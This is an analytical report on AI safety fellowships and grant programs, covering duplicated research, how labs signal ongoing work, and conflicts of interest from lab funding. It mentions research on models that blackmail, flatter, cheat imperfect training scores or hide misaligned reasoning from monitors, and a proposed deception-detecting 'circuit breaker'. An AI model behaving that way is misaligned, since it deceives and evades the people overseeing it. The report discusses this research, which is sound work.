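Repeating a lab's work is less wasteful in the AI Safety Fund than in the Alignment Project, because the Fund pays for independent tests. Even if a lab has already tested whether its model can help people make biological weapons, a regulator has good reason to want an outsider's result as well. A mathematician in the Alignment Project who spends a year on a method that a lab has abandoned may produce much less of value.

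The AI Safety Fund lost some independence when it moved to the Forum, but its grantmaking may now be better informed. The Forum's members have agreed to share information, so its staff may hear of a vulnerability before the public does. That would help them identify real bottlenecks and avoid paying for work on a flaw that a member has already fixed. It would help less with alignment methods, which the agreement does not appear to cover.

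UK AISI could get similar help without handing over its decisions. While sponsors are working with shortlisted applicants, AISI could send the labs short summaries of the proposals, with the applicants' consent, and ask which are worth discussing. Reviewing 101 summaries would take a lab a few days at most. A lab might discourage research it disliked or borrow an idea, so the sponsor should treat the lab's answer as advice and leave the decision to the panel.

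## What outsiders learn about work already under way

Outsiders can pick up positive signals, which invite outside work on a topic, negative signals, which warn people off one, and practical know-how, such as which settings make a method work and which variants fail. The know-how helps teams that have already decided to go ahead. The programs supply these three kinds of information very unevenly.

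| Program | Positive signals | Negative signals | Practical know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Public research questions | Possible on Slack, after the award | A detailed paper with code |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Broad public areas | From the mentor, in private | From the mentor, in private |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | A public list of directions; mentors' pitches | Mentors' reactions, in private | Weekly meetings; papers and tools at the end |
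| MATS, lab-employed mentors | Public stream descriptions; pitches or a project list | Mentors' reactions, and a few public statements | Weekly meetings; papers at the end |
| Alignment Project | Public research areas | No known route from the labs | Monthly calls with UK AISI's experts |
| AI Safety Fund | Calls for proposals | No known route from the labs | Published papers cited in the calls |

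Every program gives some positive signals in public, but negative signals come almost entirely from private conversation. The two funds that outside bodies run may give no negative signals.

### A refusal, a gap and an invitation

Suppose a fellow proposes an experiment and the mentor answers, "I'd pick something else." The lab may have tried the idea and failed, or a colleague may be halfway through it. The mentor may also find it dull or feel unqualified to supervise it. Each explanation calls for a different response. A fellow who knew the idea had failed could drop it or change the conditions, and one who knew a colleague was working on it could wait for the result or plan a replication. But if the mentor isn't interested, the idea may be worth pursuing elsewhere, because the lab is probably neglecting it.

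When a mentor turns down a fellow's idea without giving a reason, the refusal is weak evidence that the lab is already working on it, since mentors often turn down ideas for ordinary reasons. The refusal still saves effort if the work does overlap, but otherwise it can stop a good project that nobody else is doing.

A topic missing from a public list is even harder to interpret. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn in *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* that their list is neither comprehensive nor a list of what they are working on. They do research in some of the areas and lack the capacity for many others, but they don't say which.

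Anthropic's researchers do explain two of the gaps. They leave out tests of whether models can help build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons because they think secured labs should run those tests with governments. They say little about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a model, because their interpretability colleagues have their own blog. Without these one-sentence explanations, an outsider could easily have concluded that Anthropic thought both topics were unimportant or finished.

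Labs often study the topics they ask outsiders to study, as OpenAI did with AI critics. Anthropic's list includes the problem of training a model when the people or programs scoring it make mistakes that it can exploit. Within nine months, its staff and fellows had a paper on one way of coping with that problem. Outsiders should therefore read an invitation to work on a topic as a sign that more work is welcome, not that nobody at the lab is working on it.

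In the list, the researchers write that automatically detecting large differences between two models is, "as far as we know", an unexplored problem. At least in early 2025, an outsider could start on it with more confidence than on a topic Anthropic merely called important.

Fellows' projects are probably closer to internal work than most of the topics on this list. Anthropic describes the fellowship as a way to investigate some of its "highest priority" safety questions, and those are the questions its own teams are most likely to be working on. Fellows are more likely to overlap with internal work than an outsider who picks a neglected topic from the list, but they have a mentor who can warn them.

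### Why labs rarely give negative signals in public

A lab gives up almost nothing by sending a positive signal. The signal attracts applicants and makes the lab look generous, and competitors could have guessed most of what is in a broad list of topics. A negative signal, however, reveals something about internal results. If a lab announces that a method failed on its largest model, its rivals can skip the method, and they also learn how the lab has been using its computing power.

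Negative signals also create a problem for the mentor, even when each one seems harmless. If a mentor explains every refusal that comes down to taste but goes quiet whenever there is internal work, fellows will soon learn what the silence means. To keep the secret, the mentor has to be vague about ordinary refusals too, so a rule meant to protect a few confidential results can make all of the mentor's advice less useful.

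News of a failed experiment can also mislead people. The failure is often poor evidence against the idea, because the team may have used too small a model or made a mistake in the code. One legitimate reason to withhold work, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, is that the findings are preliminary and readers could easily misinterpret them. A fellow can ask a mentor how thorough the failed attempt was, but someone who reads "we tried this" on a web page can't, and may abandon a good idea.

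Two interpretability teams have nevertheless said publicly that they changed course. In December 2025, Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had turned away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and measures progress by experiment. The paper also links to the team's negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts people can interpret. This account is much more useful than Nanda's short statement in his MATS profile, because readers can examine the evidence and decide whether the failure applies to their own plans.

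*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including ways to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and investigations into why models misbehaved. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their reasoning may become a less reliable check.

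Anyone planning to build a monitor for unspoken reasoning now knows that a well-equipped team is working on the same thing. The update's implications for the older agenda are less clear. Lindsey justifies the change mostly by urgent new needs rather than by a failure of the old approach. An outsider could reasonably decide that full understanding is now more neglected and so more worth pursuing, though Google DeepMind's results are a reason for caution.

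Both teams had been publishing interpretability research for years, so they gave away few secrets by announcing a change of direction. Labs will find it much harder to be open about work they have never published, which is the work outsiders most need to be warned about.

### Know-how travels in papers and tools

Practical know-how reaches more people than negative signals do, because researchers can include it with work they already planned to publish. For example, OpenAI's code for weak-to-strong generalization and the Anthropic fellows' tool for attribution graphs let outsiders start from a working setup.

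A paper's list of limitations can also inform outsiders. Anthropic warns in its paper on inoculation prompting that researchers must know in advance which bad behaviour they want to prevent, and that the technique sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. In some cases, the technique's effect also shrank with longer training. A team that wants to build on the method can plan around these problems instead of spending weeks discovering them.

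Researchers write lists of limitations for methods that mostly worked. When a project fails completely, there is usually no paper, so the fellow and mentor share what they learned only with the people they happen to tell.

Labs can also share know-how with one another. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists less redundant work as a benefit of sharing safety techniques, and describes a joint exercise from that year in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. OpenAI published its findings, so outsiders could learn something about how both companies test for misalignment. The exercise gave them no way to ask about tests the companies had abandoned.

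### What a warning is worth: an invented example

The calculation below illustrates how much a well-informed mentor could save. It uses Anthropic's real rates for stipends and computing, but the probabilities, the value of replication and the cost of the mentor's time are invented.

| Step | Assumption | Result per fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a four-month project | 17 weeks at $3,850, plus four months of computing at $15,000 | About $125,000 |
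| Expected loss | 20% of projects would repeat internal work | $25,000 |
| Saving from warnings | The mentor prevents three quarters of these cases | $18,750 |
| Allowance for replication | A repeated project keeps half its value | $9,375 |
| Allowance for mentor time | Four hours of checking at $300 an hour | $8,175 |

The same calculation as a formula is

net saving = C × p × q × (1 − r) − m

where C is the cost of the project, p is the chance that it would repeat internal work, q is the share of such cases that the mentor prevents, r is the share of its value that a repeated project keeps, and m is the cost of the mentor's time.

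The estimate depends most on how much value a repeated project keeps. An accidental repeat with different models can still show whether a result holds generally, so counting the whole $125,000 as wasted would exaggerate the loss. If repeated projects kept 90% of their value, the net saving would fall to $675. If they kept none, because the idea had failed and would fail again, the net saving would be $17,550.

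The 20% is the least supported assumption, since no lab has published anything from which to estimate it. But checking would still be worthwhile at a much lower rate. With the other figures unchanged, four hours of checking saves more time than it takes, on average, if more than about 2.6% of projects (one in 39) would repeat internal work.

Mentors can also mistakenly steer fellows away from original projects. If this happens to 5% of those projects and each replacement is worth $25,000 less, it costs another $1,000 per fellowship on average and leaves $7,175. Late warnings are also worth less because the fellow has already spent part of the money.

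In the example so far, which counts only the fellow, a mentor who stops a redundant project saves $62,500, half the cost of the fellowship. Now suppose that five teams outside the program each have a 10% chance of spending $62,500 on the same idea. A public note that stopped them all would save another $31,250 on average, and with ten such teams it would save as much as the mentor's private warning. For an obvious idea, which many people are likely to have, most of the benefit could therefore come from telling people outside the program.

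### Two groups, one technique

Cases in which a program prevented duplicated work are hard to find, and would be even if they were common. A project that a mentor stops in the first week produces no paper, and a lab has little reason to announce that an outsider has unknowingly repeated its internal work. Overlaps usually become visible only when both groups publish at about the same time.

In October 2025, two groups released papers on inoculation prompting. According to a footnote in *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post about the papers, the groups learned of each other's work too late for merging to make sense. They agreed to both use the name that Daniel Tan's group had proposed, and coordinated their release.

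Eleven people wrote *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025): two Anthropic fellows, five MATS fellows, two Anthropic researchers, and one person each from Constellation and Redwood Research. Although the group was very well connected, nobody warned them in time that seven other people were working on the same technique. The second group's paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues), and UK AISI lists it on its website.

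This at least partly fits the definition of duplicated effort, because Tan's group was developing a technique without knowing that Anthropic's staff and fellows had unpublished work on it. To prevent it, mentors at Anthropic would have needed to know what Tan's group was doing, not just what their own colleagues were doing, or Tan's group would have needed to see a list of Anthropic's fellowship projects.

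The loss was probably small, because the two papers together covered a wider range of problems than either group had tried alone. Wichers and colleagues studied models that learn to cheat or flatter because the scoring during training is imperfect. Tan and colleagues added a short instruction to the training data asking for an unwanted trait. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model showed the trait much less than one trained on the unmodified data. Anthropic acknowledges that they also showed the technique can stop bad behaviour from spreading to unrelated tasks and can block the subliminal learning that Anthropic's fellows had discovered.

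If the groups had met a few months earlier, they could have divided these experiments on purpose. Their late contact still spared other researchers from having to work out that two techniques with different names were the same. In the footnote, the author thanks everyone involved for caring more about the work's impact than about personal credit. Other groups may be less generous, especially if someone needs the paper to get a job.

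The attribution graph tool remains the best candidate for a success, but no one seems to have said publicly that another group had been planning to build one.

### How far the knowledge spreads

Most people who want to know what safety research is already under way never hear a project pitch. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, repeats an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants to its fellowship. Everyone else has to rely on published papers, personal contacts and public lists. Personal contacts work well in Berkeley and London but don't reach far beyond them. For example, *On closed-door AI safety research* says results shared informally probably wouldn't reach AI labs in China.

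Public lists can at least show what people are working on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names the safety teams at each large lab and links to their agendas and papers. For Google DeepMind, it separates the team working on loss of control from those working on interpretability, automated alignment research and safeguards against misuse. An outsider could use the review to find the right person to write to, but not to learn which experiments that person has already run.

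Lists of fellowship projects are more specific. SPAR, a program that pairs mentors with people new to AI safety, published a list of 137 projects for spring 2026 that gives each project's title, summary, themes, and mentors' names and employers. In one project, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley proposed a "neural circuit breaker" that would look inside a model for signs of deception and power-seeking and stop the model before it acted. Anthropic's fellows had described these behaviors in their work on agentic misalignment.

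Anyone who reads this next to Lindsey's update can see that Berkeley and Anthropic are interested in closely related monitors. It is impossible to tell from a paragraph whether they are running the same experiments, but the list names the mentors, so someone at Anthropic who noticed an overlap could email them.

Pranjal Garg took this approach further in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* in December 2026. He had read many project descriptions during several months of applying for AI safety positions, mostly without success. He collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, labelled each with its research themes, and analysed where the field was placing its bets on new researchers. He sees fellowship projects as different from general research agendas, "more like a bet than a menu".

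Garg, a rejected applicant, made his map from public information and needed no contacts at a lab. The map is available to everyone, and it is a good way to find crowded themes that a person reading only one program's list would miss.

However, this kind of evidence has serious limits as a way to avoid duplicated effort. Themes are too broad, since two projects labelled "interpretability" may have nothing in common. Project lists show only what mentors offered, so outsiders can't tell an idea that a lab has abandoned from one that nobody has thought of. The lists also don't show which projects succeeded.

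The gaps are widest for the labs. None of the four programs belongs to a lab, so information about labs comes mainly through employees who mentor at MATS. Mentors in the Anthropic stream describe broad areas publicly but save specific projects for the pitch session. A map built from public lists will therefore tend to show university and nonprofit projects in more detail than those closest to labs' internal work.

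### Cheap ways to say more

Most proposals for helping outside researchers don't involve telling them what work is already under way. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older forum post, suggests that labs give better access to models, release research tools, publish papers, and offer free credits and mentoring. It doesn't suggest sharing what is under way, although this would take fewer resources than most of those measures.

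The easiest change would be for programs to publish their pitch lists once fellows have chosen their projects. Each entry could include a title, a one- or two-sentence description, a contact, and whether the project is taken or open. Tan's group might have spotted inoculation prompting on such a list months before the papers came out, if a pitch had described the idea clearly enough.

Fellows may object that another team could read the list and finish first. A mentor at a lab may also hold back the best ideas, or describe them too vaguely for the list to be useful. Publishing the list only after matching partly addresses the fellows' objection, because by then the fellow has a head start, a mentor and a budget. Programs could address mentors' reluctance by letting them withhold any entry without explanation. SPAR's list shows that mentors will publish detailed projects under their own names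 before the work begins, though a university professor has fewer secrets to protect than a lab employee.

Naming topics that a lab has already covered would be more valuable but would meet more resistance. A cautious lab could publish only a dated statement that "we have a team working on this", without any results. Lindsey's update is already close to that.

Labs could object that even a list of topics reveals their strategy, and for unreleased methods they may be right. Outsiders worry that a lab could discourage research that might embarrass it just by claiming to have covered the topic. They might also avoid useful replications. A lab could reduce both risks if its notice asked people to get in touch before starting, rather than to stay away, and said whether the lab would welcome an independent check.

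Programs could agree on a few standard answers for mentors to give when a fellow pitches an idea, such as "not my taste", "I can't supervise this", "talk to someone first" and "no comment". The first two would tell the fellow that the idea might still be worth doing elsewhere. Mentors would have to say "no comment" regularly, even when they had nothing to hide, or fellows would take it to mean that the lab was already doing the work. The system is somewhat artificial, and a mentor with good judgement may do better without it. But a new mentor who is unsure what the lab allows would probably say more with a list of safe answers.

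Programs could also let outsiders pitch their own projects. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that in 2024 fellows in London visited Google DeepMind, where they could discuss and pitch their projects to leading safety researchers. Like a pitch session, a visit lets several lab researchers hear about each plan at once, without anyone having to publish. This visit was poorly timed for preventing overlap, because fellows in an extension have already been working for months. An hour of such pitches in the first week would be more useful.

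The new MATS Residency could benefit even more from such a session. cleverhack describes placements of 6 to 24 months for people with their own research agendas, with advisers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because residents choose their own topics, people at the labs may not have considered them beforehand, and a redundant project could run for up to two years.

The most ambitious option is an intermediary who sees both outsiders' proposals and a summary of each lab's internal safety projects, and who owes confidentiality to both sides. The intermediary would only suggest that two groups talk, without revealing any results. The main obstacle is that each lab would have to keep its summary up to date and trust someone outside the lab with it. Each lab would also still have to decide what its staff could say once the two groups met.

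## Conflicts of interest

A mentor who tells a fellow to drop an idea may know that the lab has already tried it, or may prefer that nobody study the question because the answer could embarrass the lab. The fellow can't tell which reason applies, and even an honest mentor may not be entirely sure.

The mentor has a conflict of interest in both cases. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgement about a primary one. For a safety researcher, the primary interest is finding out how safe AI systems are and reporting it accurately. Secondary interests include money, a better job, recognition, and favours to students and colleagues. Most of these are legitimate, and the conflict exists whether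 or not they influence anyone's judgement.

Researchers with a conflict of interest often ask people to judge their work rather than the conflict. The National Academies reply that outsiders can rarely establish someone's motives, and that people able to check a result may not do so until after it has caused harm. Checking is even harder when the lab has not published its own results.

A MATS mentor employed by a lab owes confidentiality to the employer and candour to the fellow. Both duties are legitimate, so a clash between them is a conflict of obligation. A conflict of interest arises when the mentor stands to gain from the advice, for example because the fellow's idea would undermine a method the mentor is known for.

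### Five roles a lab can play

A lab can pay a researcher, choose the topic, supervise the work, review the paper before publication, and offer the researcher a job. The programs differ in which of these roles the lab takes on.

| Program | Lab pays | Lab influences topic | Lab supervises | Lab reviews papers | Lab may hire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants | Yes, with Eric Schmidt | Yes | No | No stated review; grantees had to publish | No stated link |
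| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Terms not public | No stated link |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Terms not public | Yes, openly |
| MATS, lab-employed mentors | Almost nothing | Through the mentor | Through the mentor | Possibly, for joint papers | Possibly |
| Alignment Project | In part | Funders may score proposals | No | Depends on funder and project | No stated link |
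| AI Safety Fund | In part | Through the labs' industry body | No | Open by default | No stated link |

Anthropic certainly plays four of the five roles towards its own fellows and may play the fifth. OpenAI describes its fellows' research as independent, although it selects and pays the fellows and supplies their mentors. In MATS, donors pay the fellow and the lab's influence comes through one employee, the mentor, so a fellow who falls out with the mentor doesn't depend on the mentor's employer for the stipend.

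### Paying for research and choosing the topic

A company can shape a field without influencing any individual scientist. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) calls this process "industrial selection". The company chooses from a varied pool of honest researchers, funds those whose views and methods suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The money helps them publish and win better jobs, and eventually they referee papers and edit journals. In heart research, drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that a class of drugs was safe and effective, and many of them became prominent.

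A company can also fund good research on other causes of a harm its product contributes to. Coca-Cola, for example, funded research on lack of exercise as a cause of obesity. An AI lab might similarly fund research on how criminals misuse its models but not on how its own product decisions harm ordinary users.

Some evidence suggests that companies' own safety research is selective. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Over that period, the companies focused more on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems such as bias in released models. Only 4% of company papers dealt with a group of high-stakes subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, and medical and financial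 uses.

However, the figure for universities was only 6%. If commercial interest were the main reason for the neglect, academics should have done much more of this work. They may have avoided it because companies don't share data on how people use released products. The percentages are also rough, because the researchers found these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. They counted research by the companies' own staff, but not the outside projects that labs pay for.

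Anthropic's list of topics for its safety fellows shows a similar pattern. It includes oversight, resistance to attack, control, deliberately flawed models, interpretability, security and the welfare of AI models. It omits commercial practices, such as designing a chatbot to keep people talking, though a fellow in the economics and society track might be able to study them.

There is a good innocent explanation for why a lab's programs favor the topics the lab itself works on. Mentors supervise work in areas they know, and many researchers with no ties to a lab consider the same topics the most important. A lab that has seen its models fail in testing is also in a good position to choose useful questions. No single program has to cover everything, but neglected topics need another source of money, which will be harder to find the more the field depends on labs.

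### Supervising the work

Supervision creates a more personal conflict. A mentor's reputation may rest on a particular method, and a fellow who finds that the method doesn't work has to tell the mentor, whose reference they need. Even if both are honest, the fellow might put off telling the mentor and keep running experiments until the results look better.

The evidence for such an effect in lab programs is mostly opinion. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that argues studies of scheming AI may repeat the mistakes of ape-language research half a century ago. According to the paper, a small, close-knit group writes most of these studies, and people already worried about advanced AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated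 grantmakers.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders and changed direction, which shows that lab researchers can abandon a method they are known for. But the team's leaders made that decision, and a fellow with a few months left and no permanent job would find it much harder to do the same.

The concern about scheming research is that it exaggerates danger, whereas critics usually expect industry funding to hide danger. A lab could benefit from exaggerating or hiding danger, so readers can't detect bias just by checking whether a paper makes AI look safe. According to Transformer, AI companies warn that their technology could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people to build it.

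### Reviewing papers before publication

Publication review gives a lab the most direct control over what outsiders read. It has legitimate uses, such as removing personal data or giving engineers time to fix a security flaw. The conflict arises because the same reviewers can also use it to protect the company's image.

A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound. A former researcher there said the bar for claims about how good AI will be was "much, much lower" than the bar for discussing its downsides. Both were describing papers by OpenAI's own staff. A fellow's paper might go through the same review if an OpenAI mentor is a co-author, but the company has not said whether it would.

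Meta's work with university researchers on the effects of its platforms during the 2020 American election shows that a company can influence outside research even when academics write up the results. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, the two academic leads already had ties to Meta, and the company had to approve every experiment. The project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". The peer reviewers did not know that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare these measures to air filters that a factory fits only while someone is measuring its pollution.

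Access to a lab's unreleased models or internal data can make a fellow's paper more informative, but it can also make the paper's independence harder to establish. The fellow has to trust that the lab supplied a fair sample, and other researchers can't easily check. Most Anthropic fellows avoid this problem because they work on open models and public products, which other researchers can test for themselves.

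Most of Anthropic's fellows have published papers despite any review the company carries out. But a count of published papers leaves out any projects that fellows never proposed because they expected a refusal.

### Working for a possible employer

In its January 2026 posting, Anthropic listed interest in working at the company full-time as one sign that someone might be a good fit for the fellowship. Job offers are common enough that, for many fellows, the program is also a four-month job trial.

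Anthropic's fellowship program could bias research in two ways. People who distrust Anthropic are less likely to apply, so fellows will tend to be sympathetic to the company before they start. During the program, they have a reason not to annoy the people who might hire them. Both could happen even if nobody at Anthropic rewarded loyalty or punished criticism, because fellows can only guess what the company would mind.

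Nobody appears to have measured whether fellows hold back. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) suggests comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Researchers could adapt this method to fellowships by comparing fellows who later took a job at the host lab with fellows who went elsewhere. The comparison would be imperfect, since people who want to work at a lab probably agreed with it more to begin with.

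The hope of being hired may also encourage fellows to report problems. Safety teams want to hire people who find serious problems, so a fellow who discovers a dangerous flaw in Claude gives Anthropic a strong reason to hire them. Strong researchers can usually apply to several labs and don't depend on any one of them. People outside these programs can also have a reason to hold back criticism. A university student who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to be polite about the company even if it has never funded them. Fellowships make this incentive stronger and more immediate, but it exists without them.

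### Criticising the model and criticising the company

Fellows do publish work that reflects badly on the host's models, such as the studies of blackmail and of flattery, which both found fault with Claude. Fear of losing a job offer therefore does not silence fellows completely.

A paper showing that every leading model shares a fault does not single out the host, and it supports the host's message that safety is a hard problem that deserves more research. It would be riskier to conclude that the company had released a model despite bad test results, broken a published safety commitment, or misled a regulator. None of the projects that Anthropic describes in its call for applicants examines the company's decisions in this way, so they offer little reassurance that fellows can criticize its conduct.

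That absence is weak evidence of pressure, because the program recruits people to run experiments on models, and someone using public tools couldn't find out what managers knew before a release. A journalist or a regulator is better equipped to investigate that. Still, fellows' candour about Claude doesn't prove that they would be equally candid about Anthropic. A more demanding test would be for fellows who still hope for a job there to publish a technical paper showing that one of Anthropic's safeguards, but no competitor's, fails badly.

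### Safety fellowships that also cover capabilities work

Anthropic's fellowship began as a safety program and now also takes people who work on making models more capable. In January 2026, Anthropic sought people "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" who wanted to move into safety research. By the middle of the year, it was looking for people who wanted AI to be "safe and beneficial" and hoped to move into "empirical AI research", according to the general criteria in its posting for the reinforcement learning track. Fellows in that track could work on improving Claude's capabilities in their own fields, as well as on building training tasks related to safety.

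Anthropic used one application portal for all tracks and considered applicants for every track by default, though they could state a preference. Someone attracted by the safety program might therefore be offered capabilities work, and might find it awkward to refuse if they hoped for a job later. The shared name also lets the capabilities tracks benefit from a reputation that safety fellows built.

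Anthropic has partly separated the tracks. Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects and said in the same posting that it was working to split the applications. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a job board's copy of the posting for January 2027, lists the ML systems and reinforcement learning tracks on a separate page, still under the Fellows name.

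A separate page makes people much less likely to join the wrong track. Some overlap will remain however carefully Anthropic labels the projects, because a better way to train a model can serve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic could report publications and job offers separately for each track, so that capabilities work doesn't count towards a safety program's record.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

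Researchers have studied the effects of industry money far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. Medical researchers usually collect trials of similar treatments, divide them by who paid, and compare the results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that had made such comparisons for drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials.

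The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For results that favoured the sponsor's product, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 60% of independently funded studies favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored ones would. For favourable conclusions, the ratio was 1.34. Results and conclusions also agreed less often in sponsored studies, which suggests that some authors described their findings more favourably than the data justified. The evidence on reported harms was too limited to show a difference either way.

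Cochrane found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks of their methods, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the gap. The bias probably enters when someone chooses what to compare the drug with or which results to emphasise. This matters for AI because labs and fellows often release their code, which lets others check how they ran an experiment but not why they chose it over another.

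The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials funded only by industry with trials that also had other funders. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 industry-only trials and 80% of the 106 trials with mixed funding. The difference is 12 percentage points, though the study reports it as an odds ratio of 2.9, which could be misread as a near tripling of the rate. Mixed funding may have made the trials more independent, or companies may have paid the full cost of the trials they were most confident about. Either way, the result is a modest argument for sharing the cost, as the labs do in the Alignment Project.

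These figures do not transfer directly to fellows' papers. A drug company wants its drug to beat the alternative, but it is less obvious what result a lab would want from a paper on how models deceive. Much alignment research is closer to basic science, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* acknowledges that less is known about how industry money affects basic science. The medical evidence applies best to studies of whether a lab's safeguard works or whether its model is safe enough to release. Those studies resemble trials of a sponsor's product, so they warrant the most caution when the lab has paid for them.

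### What researchers know about technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), the best-known comparison of technology companies with an earlier industry, examines their funding of universities alongside that of tobacco companies. The tobacco companies' motives became public when lawsuits released internal documents. The tobacco industry's research council spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and the companies then cited their spending as proof of social responsibility.

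Abdalla and Abdalla also counted financial ties among computer science professors at four leading North American universities. Of the 149 whose funding they could trace, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 58%, and almost all of them had some financial tie once the researchers included student funding and past jobs. In a group that small, the difference between 52% and 58% could easily be due to chance. The researchers couldn't trace the funding of many other professors, and if none of those had received company money, the figures would fall to 29% and 39%.

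The count shows that ties were common, but it doesn't show whether they changed anyone's findings. Abdalla and Abdalla don't claim that the companies intended to influence academics, and they admit that the tobacco analogy is imperfect and polarising. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and its harms are harder to trace than lung cancer from smoking. They studied professors with independent careers, who can turn down a grant more easily than a fellow can argue with a mentor.

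*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. Judging by the acknowledgements, companies had funded about 10% of the papers published between 2018 and 2022. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 2% of papers that reported no funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another. This suggests that company money goes to influential work, or makes work influential, but the study did not examine whether the findings favoured the funder, and its data end before the lab programs began.

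Bosten and Kleinberg treated any author employed by a company as having a conflict of interest, and found at least one such author in 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language processing. They stress that such a conflict is not necessarily harmful. By their measure, every paper that a fellow writes with a lab-employed mentor would have a conflict of interest.

The most informative recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It found ties for 49% of the papers, but the published text revealed ties for only 20%. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had one that arguably should have been disclosed. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the industry support.

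In social media research, industry ties were more common than expected in studies of people who share misinformation, and rarer in studies of how the platforms work. The researchers who found this pattern say they can't prove that company money caused it. Similarly, the safety researchers closest to AI labs study real faults in models, while the labs' own choices get less attention. Social media researchers also depend on companies for data, much as safety researchers depend on labs for access to unreleased models. But AI labs openly invite people to find faults in their products, which social media companies have seldom done.

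### Which safeguards would help

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Zhu and colleagues' study of training on wrong answers and one of the theoretical papers on weak-to-strong generalization both name their OpenAI Superalignment grants in the acknowledgements. Readers learn who helped fund the work, but not who suggested the question, whether the company could have changed the paper, or whether an author hoped to work there. For a fellow's paper, these missing facts matter more than the funding source, which readers can often guess from the author's affiliation.

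Announcements by MATS and Anthropic often leave such facts out. The ACL, the main organisation for language-processing research, does not require conference papers to state conflicts of interest, and Bosten and Kleinberg recommend adding a checkbox. A short note would be better for fellowships. It could state who proposed the project, who had the right to review the paper, and whether any author had applied for or accepted a job at the lab.

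Even good disclosure doesn't make research less biased, though it lets readers be more sceptical. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, yet sponsored trials still favour the sponsor. Disclosure also relies on authors to recognise their own conflicts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that many technology researchers leave out company ties because they think them irrelevant.

A guaranteed right to publish would deal with publication review more directly. The contract could give the lab 30 days to ask for the removal of confidential information or to fix a security flaw, and then let the authors publish whatever the lab thought of the conclusions. OpenAI's Superalignment grants went further in one respect by requiring recipients to make their results public. If Anthropic rarely interferes with fellows' papers, as the number of publications suggests, this guarantee would barely restrict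 it. The guarantee would not help a fellow who avoids a topic from the start or worries about getting a good reference.

Selection by an outside body, as in the Alignment Project, makes it harder for a lab to fund only the people it likes. A nonprofit policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) described funding student fellowships at universities for a similar reason, believing that academic institutions offer ethical oversight and more neutral research. But outside selectors may share the labs' outlook. Transformer describes AI safety funders and researchers living and working in the same few buildings, so a formally independent panel can still prefer ideas that are popular at labs. Including people from other disciplines would help more than moving the decision to another organisation.

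The lab could also fund researchers without requiring a particular topic, output or progress report, so that they can pursue an inconvenient result without explaining it to the funder. OpenAI's Superalignment grants came fairly close to this. The hope of another grant would still give the funder some influence, which a lab could reduce by making grants longer or ruling out renewal. But a researcher who never talks to the lab is less likely to learn that a project repeats the lab's internal work.

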